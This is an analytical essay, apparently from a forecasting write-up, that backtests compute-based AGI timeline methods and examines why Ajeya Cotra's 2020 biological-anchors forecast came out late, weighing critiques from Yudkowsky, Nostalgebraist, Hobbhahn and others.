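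The first two depend on scale and make up 88% of the gain in orders of magnitude. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the period might be only about 20-fold, while Moore's law gives 32-fold over ten years. For someone training very small models, methods may therefore have improved more slowly than chips, although earlier estimates implied that methods had improved much faster.

The transformer fits Xu's description well, since its main advantage over the LSTM is that it improves more with added compute. Xu had cited an earlier comparison of the same two designs. The transformer also fits Moravec's view that good ideas achieve little on weak machines, but someone still had to invent it. Ho and colleagues put its value at only about sevenfold, or nearly two years of algorithmic progress, but their formula didn't let the advantage grow with scale in the same way.

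Gundlach and colleagues also found that the measured yearly rate depends on which old method the researcher picks for comparison. A series of ever larger modern transformers appears to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over a simpler transformer stays constant at twofold. A rapid rate in the past therefore doesn't guarantee any improvement over the methods in use today.

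This research has major limitations. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, so the result for 2023 relies on extrapolating across roughly five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might close some of the gap. They also didn't test the effect of training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the recent improvement. Developers now filter their data heavily and generate much of it with other models. Capabilities rose in the year before Epoch AI's review without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than old ideas becoming more useful at larger scale.

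If much of the gain from better methods depends on scale, forecasters can't treat compute and methods as separate trends. Suppose more compute and better methods each triple effective compute every year, and half of the gain from methods, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from running existing ideas at larger scale. If compute stops growing, better methods will raise effective compute only about 1.7-fold a year. A forecaster who treated the two trends as independent would still expect methods to triple it, and would predict AGI much too early.

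### The compute used to find better methods

The studies so far count only the compute used to train each model, but developers use far more on experiments to decide what to train. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. If those experiments produced a better method, the studies count the gain as algorithmic progress, even though OpenAI might not have found the method with fewer chips.

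Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. A method that becomes valuable at scale can also look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers with little compute may discard the best ideas.

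Some compute is also missing from the records because it was used to train a different model. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model called BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train. But it learned from BERT's outputs, so developers had to train BERT first. Counting only DistilBERT's own training gives a thirtyfold gain in efficiency.

Companies bought more chips partly because researchers had found methods that kept improving with scale. If researchers had stayed with methods that stopped improving early, companies would have had little reason to spend so much. Statistics that attribute a larger share of progress to compute are therefore compatible with the view that a few ideas made the spending worthwhile.

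To separate the two, researchers would need cases where one changed and the other didn't. Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative price of labour and compute to estimate how well one can replace the other in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. A better test would be to keep compute fixed and see whether progress continues.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated something like this, with compute and the number of human researchers fixed while AI did more of the research. Progress accelerated by itself in 49% of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency improves, because existing estimates differ tenfold. The model covers only the compute that runs the AI researchers. It leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether methods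 would keep improving without more compute for those.

### What "main driver" can mean

If the main driver is the input that grew most, it was compute from 2014 to 2023. Compute grew by six orders of magnitude, while methods improved by a little over four. Shulman's emphasis on compute was right for the period before he wrote. Nobody can confidently extend that result to 2026, because some plausible estimates of algorithmic progress are now higher than the growth in compute and others are lower.

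The evidence is against the stronger claim that compute alone would have been enough. Old chess programs can't reach modern strength with any practical amount of compute, and an LSTM falls further behind a transformer as both get more compute. Kosoy was right about this, which weakens any forecast that assumes AGI will arrive as soon as there is enough hardware.

It is more plausible that compute set the pace of progress, because it determined when new methods became useful and how quickly researchers could find them. The experiments on scale and the large share of compute that goes to research both support this, though the first relies on a long extrapolation and the second on an estimate for a single company. The claim fits frontier models better than cheap copies of existing models, where methods have clearly contributed more.

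Even this version gives only partial support to Moravec and Kurzweil, who mainly forecast how much computing a fixed sum would buy. At the rate Epoch AI measured, doubling every 2.46 years, GPU performance per dollar would have grown about 13-fold between 2014 and 2023, while training compute grew a million-fold. Specialised AI chips improved more than that trend shows, but most of the increase must have come from developers spending far more on each model. Shulman's argument included this growth in investment, which a forecast based only on the price of computers would have missed.

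## What would the method have said in earlier decades?

A forecast based on computing power, using the figures available in 1988, 1998 or 2010, would put human-level AI between 2027 and 2030 if it arrives only when a $1,000 computer is powerful enough. If a billion-dollar project is enough, the same figures put its arrival no later than 2010. Including the computation needed for training can move the date to anywhere from before 2010 to the 2090s.

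### What a fair backtest needs

A backtest applies a forecasting method as if in an earlier year and compares the forecast with what happened. Its usual flaw is look-ahead bias, in which the tester lets later knowledge into the calculation.

To avoid this, the tester should use only inputs from sources of the time. A forecaster in 2010 couldn't have used Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.46 years for GPUs, because it rests on data up to 2021. The tester should also choose the rule before seeing the result. Moravec assumed first a huge public project, then a weapons-laboratory supercomputer, and finally a personal computer. Anyone who picks the personal computer today already knows that the dates predicted from the other two passed without AI. The tester should also define the target in advance, since today's AI counts as AGI under some definitions and falls well short under others.

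Yudkowsky doubted that anybody could meet these conditions. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argued that a person with hindsight can search a thousand possible trends for one that fits, then claim that everything happened on schedule. He compared this to claiming that a coin always lands heads on certain occasions, while being free to decide afterwards which occasions count. He could not recall anyone who had used such a trend to predict the AI of 2020.

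The Open Philanthropy character in Yudkowsky's dialogue turns the argument on him, saying that in 1988 his view that engineers find more efficient routes than biology did would have suggested AGI before 2010. Yudkowsky gave this criticism some weight, because he had made the same mistake. As a teenager he hoped for superintelligence by 2005, and in 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity. He now thinks the correct answer at the time was "I don't know", which a backtest can't evaluate.

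### Did earlier years also point to 2050?

Yudkowsky said Cotra's report fit Platt's law, the half-serious rule that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. Applying her method to the data available in earlier decades could test this criticism. If the method would already have given 2050 in 1990, the predicted wait then would have been sixty years, and the thirty-year wait in 2020 would be a coincidence.

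The Open Philanthropy character in Yudkowsky's dialogue makes this defence. He says the report tries to show that the same method, applied in earlier years, "would also have pointed to around 2050". But Yudkowsky wrote that line, and he gives no years, inputs or results for a reader to check. The character later insists that the model fits the past very well. When Yudkowsky's own character asks how, Yudkowsky leaves the answer blank and notes that he can't predict it.

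Karnofsky didn't take up the claim in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He wrote that in 1990 he and Cotra would probably have given a later date than Moravec, but only out of general caution. He said they wouldn't have made estimates like the 2020 ones, because there was too little information for that to make much sense.

A forecaster in earlier decades would have lacked several of Cotra's inputs. Her exponent for training data came mainly from experiments with language models, and her ratio of compute to parameters came from the largest neural networks of 2020. Her tenfold allowance for clumsy engineering was also an estimate for 2020. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra compared eyes with cameras, which are still worse by several measures but keep improving. Because engineering improves over time, the allowance should be larger for 1990, but nobody knows by how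 much.

A forecaster in the 1990s would also have pictured training very differently. Cotra mentions that the chess computer Deep Blue used a great deal of computation but had few learned parameters, tuned on thousands of master games. Anyone who took Deep Blue as the model for future AI would have concluded that training takes almost no computation. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Moravec, who wrote at a time when researchers programmed a chess search and then simply ran it. Using thousands or billions of times more computation to train a system than to run it became normal only with deep learning.

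### Could old methods have matched GPT-2 and AlphaGo?

Yudkowsky also proposed two tests of Cotra's assumption that better methods halve the compute requirement every two to three years. If she was right, he argued, researchers should be able to do the following:

- match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, with methods from before the transformer and about twice GPT-2's compute;
- play Go at a professional level with the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading professional in 2016.

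The arithmetic is fair, since one halving every two and a half to three years gives a factor of 10 to 16 over ten years. At the faster rate that researchers had measured in image recognition, one halving every 16 months, the factor for Go would be about 180. Yudkowsky thought even a factor of that size was beside the point, because in 2006 researchers were only just learning to train networks more than a few layers deep.

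Later experiments go against the first prediction. Gundlach and colleagues tested models far smaller than GPT-2 and found that an LSTM already needed 8 to 29 times as much compute as a modern transformer. Better tuning would have to improve the LSTM enormously to reduce that multiple to two. Nobody has run a comparable test for Go. Hippke's experiments in chess showed that old programs gain less and less from extra compute, so a multiple of 16 for Go may also be far too low.

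Cotra replied in the comments that this wasn't what she meant by a year's compute requirement. She imagines a team of good researchers, about the size of AlphaGo's, starting work in that year. The team has two to five years and unlimited money to buy compute, data and low-skilled labour at that year's prices. The requirement is the amount of compute used in the cheapest plan that works. She admitted that the definition was convoluted, but said she had found nothing better after about ten hours of thought.

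Under Cotra's definition, a team that started in 2016 could have invented the transformer, as Google's researchers did a year later, and then trained something like GPT-2 with it. The LSTM experiments therefore don't refute the halving time. Cotra guessed that such a team would have needed somewhat more compute than GPT-2 used, and that matching AlphaGo several years early would have taken significantly more.

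But the definition also makes the halving time nearly impossible to measure. No team has ever had unlimited compute, so we can't observe what one would have invented. Cotra based her estimate on image-recognition data that compare published methods, which is closer to Yudkowsky's reading of the halving time than to the one she had defined.

Kokotajlo suggested a simpler reply, that the halving time is an average and tasks where a breakthrough happens improve much faster. On that view, GPT-2 and Go are unrepresentative because Yudkowsky chose two of the field's most famous breakthroughs. This is a reasonable defence of the average, but it is less helpful for predicting when AGI will arrive, because AGI is a single target and nobody knows whether a breakthrough will make most of the difference in reaching it.

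### A backtest from 1978 to 2010

The simplest form of the method needs only a brain-compute estimate, a price and a growth rate, and forecasters had published all three by 1978. The backtest below uses these rules:

- **Brain.** The estimate is Moravec's for 1978, 1988 and 1998, and Kurzweil's lower figure, from 2005, for 2010.
- **Growth.** Computing per dollar rises tenfold every five years, the rate Moravec measured in the 1970s. That is the same as doubling every 18 months.
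- **Budget.** The buyer spends either $1,000 or $1 billion. In 1978, $1 billion was the price of the million small computers that Moravec thought could match a brain.
- **Target.** The forecast succeeds if AI can do roughly what people can do by the crossing date.

Prices are harder to establish. For 1978, the backtest uses Moravec's estimate that $1,000 bought about a million operations per second. For 1988, it uses his recollection in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that a workstation of that speed cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s, and assumes $30,000. For 1998, Moravec's figures imply that a $1,000 computer was a million times too slow, or 10^8 operations per second. For 2010, Legg's PC with two graphics cards, at an assumed price of $2,500, gives 4 × 10^12.

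In 1988, $1,000 bought about 3 × 10^4 operations per second, and matching the brain required 10^13. Closing that gap of 8.5 orders of magnitude would take 42 years, so a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2030. A $1 billion project would start six orders of magnitude ahead and match it in 2000.

The table also accounts for training in two ways. The "lifetime" column assumes that training a system means running it at the brain's speed for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Finishing in one year would take a machine 32 times as fast as the brain, which adds seven and a half years to the wait. Anyone could have done this calculation in 1978. The last column applies Cotra's 2020 formula to each year's brain estimate, with a horizon of about nine hours and a requirement that halves every three years after 2020.

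| Forecast from | Brain estimate (operations per second) | $1,000 machine runs a brain | $1 billion project runs a brain | $1 billion project, lifetime training | $1 billion project, Cotra's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 10^12 | 2008 | 1978 | 1986 | 2027 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | 2030 | 2000 | 2008 | 2044 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | 2028 | 1998 | 2006 | 2045 |
| 2010 | 10^16 | 2027 | Before 2010 | Before 2010 | 2050 |

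The 1978 forecast for a $1,000 machine correctly predicted the hardware but not the AI. By 2009, $1,000 worth of graphics cards could perform more than 10^12 operations per second, but no human-level AI followed. It is too early to judge the three later dates.

The method gives a wrong date every time if it assumes a $1 billion project, whether the project needs only enough computing power to run a brain or enough to train for a lifetime. This weakens the case for the method, because companies built today's leading AI with billion-dollar budgets. The rule that gives plausible dates assumes someone buying a $1,000 personal computer, and such buyers had little to do with building those systems. That rule may work only because it adds about thirty years to the forecast, which happens to allow for training, failed ideas and everything else the early forecasters left out.

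### The choices that hindsight could influence

Each input above had a defensible alternative at the time, and knowing how things turned out could easily influence a tester's choice between the two.

| Choice | Alternative available then | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Price in 1978: $1,000 for a PDP-10's speed | About $1 million, the sort of price laboratories paid for their computers | $1,000 machine moves from 2008 to 2023 |
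| Largest budget in 1988: $1 billion | $10 million, the supercomputer in Moravec's book | Project moves from 2000 to 2010 |
| Growth in 1998: doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 12 or 24 months, both in Moravec's data | $1,000 machine moves from 2028 to 2018 or 2038 |
| Brain in 2010: Kurzweil's 10^16 | Moravec's 10^14 | $1,000 machine moves from 2027 to 2017 |

The method's reputation depends most on which price is used for 1978. With the laboratories' price, the first forecast gives 2023 and all four rows fall within seven years of one another, but with Moravec's own price, one of the four has clearly failed. Moravec's price suits his forecast better, although the laboratories' price was more realistic, because he was writing about cheap microprocessors and expected them to take over.

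Some hindsight is unavoidable in this test. Every brain estimate here comes from Moravec or Kurzweil because they are still read, and they are still read partly because their dates look good. A tester in 1978 might instead have asked McCarthy, who thought existing computers were already sufficient, and the calculation would have shown no shortage of computing power. Moravec's figure for workstation prices comes from an account he wrote in 2004. The table also treats a PDP-10's instructions and a graphics card's FLOP as equal, though graphics cards reach their full speed only on certain kinds of work. Correcting that would move the 2010 forecast later.

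### Why the dates look stable

From 1988 to 2010, the date for a $1,000 machine moves by only three years, because two larger changes mostly offset each other. Computing became cheaper much faster than tenfold every five years, which alone would have made the date about 18 years earlier. But the brain estimate rose a thousandfold, which made it 15 years later. If every forecaster had kept Moravec's brain estimate of 10^13, the dates would have been 2030, 2023 and 2012.

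Moravec had a biological reason for raising his estimate, and Kurzweil calculated his own, so there is little reason to suspect that either chose his number to keep a predicted date. But two large changes cancelled out, and nobody in 1988 could have counted on that. The forecasts also share a growth rate and most of their sources, so their three dates near 2028 should count as closer to one forecast than to three separate successes.

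The last column shows how somebody could honestly believe the method had always pointed to 2050. It gives 2044 when started from 1988, 2045 from 1998 and 2050 from 2010. The same medium-horizon calculation with Cotra's own 2020 inputs gives about 2048. The wait shrinks from 56 years in 1988 to 40 in 2010 and about 28 in 2020, so the method doesn't follow Platt's law.

This agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on giving a forecaster in 1988 a training formula from 2020. With that formula, the date changes between starting years only if prices depart from their trend or the brain estimate changes, however wrong the resulting compute requirement is. With Cotra's short horizon of 32 seconds, the three dates become 2034, 2035 and 2040. With her long horizon of one year, they become 2054, 2055 and 2060. These two sets are about as stable as the original dates, and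 at most one of the three sets can be right. A stable date is therefore evidence that somebody projected hardware well, but almost no evidence about how much compute AGI needs.

Without Cotra's formula, a forecaster in 2010 who wanted to include training had little to work with. Multiplying the brain's speed by a human lifetime implied that a billion-dollar project could already have succeeded. The other available figure was an estimate of 10^43 operations for evolution, which a billion-dollar project would reach in about 2094 if computing power per dollar grew tenfold every five years. Cotra described a similar divide in her AXRP interview. Some people thought that computers were already powerful enough and AGI could come any day, while others thought it was perhaps 70 years off. She wanted her report to fill the gap between these views, and it did so by estimating the computation needed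 to train a brain-sized network. That estimate depended on experiments that nobody had done in 2010.

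## Why did the 2020 forecast come out about twenty years too late?

The forecast came out late mainly because Ajeya Cotra expected AI methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI measured roughly a threefold improvement per year. Scott Alexander drew this conclusion on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, using a report card John Crox had compiled in 2025. Nobody can yet say exactly how late the forecast was. Alexander compared Cotra's forecast of the 2050s with the dates people in the field now discuss, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

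### Forecast and outcome

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, rebuilt Cotra's model so that AI could speed up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's data for the years since 2020, and Alexander extended the comparison to Cotra's model.

| Input | Cotra's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
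| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then 1.4-fold growth a year | About 2.5-fold growth a year |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3-fold a year | 1.35-fold to 1.6-fold a year |
| Length of training runs | No growth | Runs became longer |
| Physical compute (the three rows above combined) | About 2.8-fold a year | 3.6-fold a year |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold a year | 3.0-fold a year |
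| Effective compute | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |

The number 3.6 means different things in the two columns. In the forecast column, it is the growth of effective compute, which includes better methods. In the outcome column, it is the growth of physical compute alone, which better methods then multiply by three.

Cotra forecast physical compute well. GPT-3 cost a few million dollars to train, and she expected somebody to spend a billion on a training run five years later. Her inputs put the largest run of 2025 at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4.5, released that year, used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost perhaps $400 million. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall in the table's last row, measured in orders of magnitude.

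### What the growth rate does to the date

Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold growth a year, covering that distance would take about 22 years (12 divided by log₁₀ 3.6, which is 0.556), so counting from 2020, AGI would arrive in 2042. At 10.7-fold growth a year, it would take about 12 years, and AGI would arrive in 2032.

That accounts for only ten of the twenty years, because the growth rate in Cotra's forecast falls over time. Her inputs imply nearly fourfold growth a year on average from 2020 to 2030, but most of that comes from an early jump in spending. From 2025 onwards they imply about 2.3-fold growth a year, and less after 2040. At 2.3-fold, growing by twelve orders of magnitude would take 33 years, until 2053. Crox likewise put growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5-fold a year, well below 3.6.

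A fairer test is to go back to the calculation for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, which gave 2048, and change one input at a time.

| Change to the medium-horizon calculation | Year AGI becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2048 |
| Methods improve threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, then at Cotra's rate | 2041 |
| Physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year after 2025, methods at Cotra's rate | 2036 |
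| Methods improve threefold a year throughout | 2032 |
| Methods improve threefold throughout and physical compute grows 3.6-fold after 2025 | 2030 |

Alexander wrote that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close, and the table supports this. But only seven years of the change come from progress made by 2025. The rest comes from assuming that the faster growth will continue until AGI arrives. If growth slows to the rates Cotra expected, her date is about seven years too late.

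There are practical reasons to expect growth in physical compute to slow somewhat. Crox estimated that sustaining it beyond about 2030 would require data centres costing close to a trillion dollars, and he assumed in his main scenario that growth would gradually slow from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year.

### How Crox reached 2030

According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's model gives 2030 when it uses Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox made two changes, only one of which was to the growth rates. The two changes moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

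Crox also lowered Davidson's estimate of the compute needed for AGI. Crox guessed that the best AI systems of 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, using about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% of tasks to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Together, these imply a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times lower than Davidson's 10^36. The model gives a date of 2032 with the lower requirement and Davidson's original growth rates, and late 2028 with both changes. Crox's date of 2030 is an average over a range of scenarios.

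Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with data. It was based partly on a METR test in which AI systems from late 2024 scored about as well as human researchers when both had roughly four hours. The guess matters little, because lowering it to 1% raises the requirement only to 5 × 10^32. Davidson's six orders of magnitude matter much more, and nobody has measured them. Crox's conservative scenario assumes eight orders of magnitude and a starting point of 1%, which raises the requirement to 10^35 and puts full automation in the mid-2030s. In the aggressive scenario, AI can automate every task by the end of 2026.

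Crox replaced both the growth rates in Davidson's model and its estimate of how much compute AGI needs, which is the quantity biological anchors were meant to estimate. So the 2030 date doesn't show that growth rates were the model's only error.

### One study of image classifiers

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mostly from the 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2019, stopping each when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the breakthrough model of 2012. The most efficient needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. The compute required had therefore halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

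Cotra had some supporting evidence. The time commercial software took to solve a class of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months for two decades, with hardware held constant. Grace's older study covered six fields, and Paul Christiano thought its results fitted halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra decided not to examine that study in detail, because most of it concerned other kinds of software and predated the boom in deep learning.

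Cotra then lengthened her estimate of the halving time to two to three years, mainly because researchers can't directly optimise a transformative model that doesn't exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" here, and that some readers would want to shorten the halving time instead.

With the unadjusted 16 months from the best study available to Cotra, the medium-horizon calculation gives 2039 instead of 2048. With today's estimate of threefold progress, it gives 2032. The adjustment therefore accounts for about nine years of the error, and the low starting figure for another seven.

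Alexander attributes the low starting figure to AlexNet being an easy target. Measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones, and the frontier of AI is a hard task. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation, since the transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale. Mertens and colleagues found that methods contributed less at the frontier than below it, which fits less well. Their figure for improvements shared across the industry works out at about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the medium-horizon calculation gives about 2035.

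### Two earlier warnings

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model, though elaborate, rested on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If computers keep getting cheaper, they will eventually be powerful enough for almost any route to AI, including rerunning evolution. To support this argument, Nostalgebraist varied the model's hardware assumptions. With Cotra's assumptions, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 was 78%. It fell to 52% if computing became only about 900 times cheaper, and to 34% if computing never became any cheaper.

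These results are roughly what the model should produce, though some readers took them as proof that it was broken. Cotra spread her probability over about twenty orders of magnitude of compute, so losing three or four of them should remove 15 to 20 percentage points. Moore's law has also mattered less than Nostalgebraist thought, because spending has grown and methods have improved much faster than hardware prices have fallen.

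Nostalgebraist gave a better warning almost in passing, pointing out that the 34% came entirely from Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. She had spent little time on that forecast and based it on one paper about image classifiers. Nostalgebraist complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things", and Alexander called this spiritually correct, since a complicated model did depend on one or two rough guesses. But Nostalgebraist took this as a reason to trust the numbers less and didn't say that progress would be faster than Cotra assumed.

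In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that Cotra's forecast was too late. He thought methods would improve faster than Cotra expected and that her model gave too little weight to early dates. He wrote that he had not looked for disagreements that would bring the date forward, and would have reported a later date if his changes had produced one. He had about two more years of data than Cotra, but he soon found his own forecast too late as well. In December 2023, he moved his median to 2030 or earlier, which was sooner than the most aggressive prediction in his original post.

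Hobbhahn also objected, as Matthew Barnett had earlier, that Cotra should have used ranges instead of single values for hardware prices and algorithmic progress. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster in 2020 thought methods were equally likely to improve at Cotra's rate, at the rate in the image study, or threefold a year. The medium-horizon calculation then gives 2048, 2039 and 2032, respectively. The middle date is 2039, nine years earlier than the date from Cotra's rate alone, and a date in the early 2030s gets a third of the probability. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI by 2030.

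### Did the extreme anchors cancel out?

Cotra's weights support Alexander's claim that her highest and lowest anchors cancelled out. She put 35% of the probability on the anchors below the medium-horizon one. She also put 35% above it, with 25% on the higher anchors and 10% on the possibility that none of the anchors is enough. The median therefore falls within the medium-horizon anchor.

The balance came from the weights, though, which Cotra chose by judgment. If she had moved the long-horizon anchor's 15% weight to the short-horizon anchor, the median requirement would have been about ten times lower and the forecast date nearly three years earlier.

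The extreme anchors also cancel out only in the median. The medium-horizon anchor alone would have given almost no chance of AGI by 2030, because it required about 400,000 times more compute than Cotra thought anybody could afford that year. Nearly all of the model's 8% probability of AGI by 2030 came from the lower anchors. Dropping the extreme anchors would therefore have kept the median, which now looks too late, but removed most of the probability on the earlier dates that now look plausible.

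Alexander's other defence is that the choice between horizons hardly matters over twelve orders of magnitude, but this is true only if growth is fast. The short and long horizons differ by seven orders of magnitude. Crossing that gap takes about seven years if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, but 19 years at the 2.3-fold annual growth in Cotra's forecast. The anchors seem unimportant in hindsight partly because effective compute grew much faster than Cotra expected.

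He also wrote that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, since AI can already do tasks that take people seconds or hours without having become AGI. But Cotra's horizon is how long feedback takes to arrive during training, not how long a task the model can complete. A model trained on almost instant feedback can still finish hours of work, which is, if anything, evidence for short horizons.

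A better way to test an anchor is to check whether AI has already used the compute it calls for. Effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, passing the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 FLOP around 2025. AI did not transform the economy that year, so the lifetime anchor was probably too low. At that rate, effective compute will reach the short-horizon anchor's 10^31 FLOP in about 2028.

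### The case against the method

One respondent on the forum LessWrong rejected Alexander's favourable verdict and argued that a forecast should be judged by whether it was right. By that standard, Cotra's forecast was bad, however careful her reasoning looked, and Yudkowsky's was much better. The respondent thought the report had probably also led to worse decisions by effective altruists, whose movement included Open Philanthropy. Those decisions could have been costly because Open Philanthropy had about $20 billion, which *Biological Anchors* describes as probably most of the money in AI safety.

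Judging forecasts by their results is sensible, but Cotra's was harder to get right than Yudkowsky's. She gave a probability for every year, while he said only that he expected AGI before 2050 and declined to name a date. Cotra's report also helped some readers even though its median did not, because they put their own numbers into her model when it was new, got dates around 2030, and gave up their earlier expectation of about 2050.

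The respondent's main argument was about chains of estimates. People can often estimate an unknown number by multiplying several rough guesses, a technique named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by less than a factor of five.

To illustrate, the respondent estimated the number of car dealerships in the United States. The estimate assumed that 300 million people each buy a car every five years, that each sale takes two hours, that salespeople work 2,000 hours a year, and that each dealership employs ten of them. This gives 6,000 dealerships. The respondent gave the true number as 60,000, so the estimate was off by a factor of ten even on a familiar subject. If one assumption is badly wrong, the answer will be too, even if the other assumptions are good.

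Errors in growth rates make the problem worse because they compound. Cotra's estimate of 1.3-fold growth a year was too low by a factor of 2.3, which is close to what a Fermi estimate can tolerate. After twelve years, that error makes effective compute more than 20,000 times too small. But the forecast was for a date, which depends on the logarithm of compute, so the error shrinks again. If AGI arrives in 2030, the wait will have been ten years instead of the thirty Cotra predicted. Being wrong by a factor of three is normal for a Fermi estimate, but anyone who relied on this one would have planned for AGI to arrive twenty years too late.

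The compute requirement is the part of the forecast most likely to be hopelessly wrong, because if 2020 methods could never produce AGI, no amount of compute would be enough. Cotra allowed a 10% chance that none of her anchors would be enough. The respondent doubted that anyone could choose such weights sensibly without understanding how intelligence works.

As evidence, the respondent pointed to the evolution anchor. More than 90% of the computation it counts took place in nematodes and similarly simple animals, whose nerve cells had no bearing on how humans evolved. Alexander had found the calculation impressive. The respondent thought that its author should have seen the result as a sign that the whole process had lost touch with reality. The comparison was with an economist who predicts 2.5% growth but gives a tenth of the probability to the return of Christ and another tenth to aliens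 sharing their technology. Those two possibilities might cancel out, but a government would still want a new economist. (The respondent admitted that this was an exaggeration.)

The nematodes made almost no difference to the date. Removing 90% of the computation lowers the evolution anchor by one order of magnitude, and Cotra gave that anchor only 10% of the weight. She also used it as a generous upper limit, so including irrelevant animals is a forgivable mistake. The objection is stronger as a criticism of her judgment. She could not check any anchor against a known case, so an absurd anchor and a sensible one went into the same average, distinguished only by the weights she chose.

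### Does repairing one input vindicate the model?

Alexander was encouraged that correcting one or two inputs would have made Cotra's forecast seem prescient. But a model with enough adjustable inputs can produce any date. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and methods improve twofold a year, twelve orders of magnitude take 14 years, and AGI arrives in 2034. If methods improve tenfold a year, it arrives in 2028, and if they improve fiftyfold, in 2025. All three rates of improvement lie within Epoch AI's 80% range for algorithmic progress.

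Some readers suspect that if Cotra had found a higher figure for algorithmic progress in 2020, she would have adjusted something else, perhaps without noticing, to keep a date that sounded respectable. They point out that in 2022 she made several separate changes that moved her median ten years earlier, just as opinion in the field was moving the same way. Alexander considered the suspicion and came to doubt it, because the study she relied on left her little freedom in choosing that figure. She did have freedom in choosing the anchors and their weights, so the suspicion is hard to rule out, but nobody has produced direct evidence for it.

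The correction is more credible than ordinary curve-fitting because Ho and colleagues estimated threefold progress from the records of 231 language models, using a method that does not depend on when AGI arrives. Cotra had also published forecasts of spending and hardware prices, which made the model testable, and those forecasts held up fairly well.

But there is no solid evidence yet to check the corrected date against. Alexander wrote that 2030 "matches the current vibes", meaning that it agrees with other forecasts. Many of the people who made those forecasts learned to think in terms of effective compute from Cotra's report, so their agreement with a corrected version of her model is weak evidence that it is right.

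Correcting the growth rates does not test Cotra's estimates of how much compute AGI requires, because Epoch AI's data measure only how fast effective compute has grown. If growth continues at 10.7-fold a year, effective compute will reach the medium-horizon requirement in about 2031 and even the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP in about 2037. If AGI arrives between the short-horizon date of 2028 and the early 2030s, Cotra's central anchors will have been roughly right and her growth rates wrong. If it arrives much later despite that growth, the anchors were wrong too, and the original date of 2050 could prove closer than the corrected one because the two errors cancelled out.

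## Did new methods break the trend, as the critic expected?

New methods haven't broken the trend so far, although they drive much more of AI's progress than Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky looks right that AGI will arrive before 2050, but his more specific guesses about methods have done badly. Reasoning models produced a jump equal to perhaps two years of progress, which is compatible with a compute-based forecast. Progress in 2026 is harder to reconcile with one, because some leading models now take less compute to train than the largest models of early 2025.

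### How Yudkowsky's own predictions did

Yudkowsky made several claims in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that we can check. The best known is that his median date for AGI was well before 2050. Most dates now discussed in the field fit that claim, though the LEAP panel, using a stricter definition, still gave 2050 this spring. The claim was fairly safe, because Cotra's model already gave a 46% chance of AGI by 2050. Even if Yudkowsky had been 90% sure, an arrival in the 2040s would favour his view over hers by only about two to one. An arrival by 2030 would favour his view more strongly, since her model gave that just an 8% chance, but we can't say how much more because he gave no probability for any year.

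He also suspected that the gains from scaling up the GPT design would level off not far beyond GPT-3. That looks wrong, since GPT-4.5 took about a thousand times as much compute to train as GPT-3 and was much more capable. When OpenAI published data on its later models, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concluded that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, was still producing gains.

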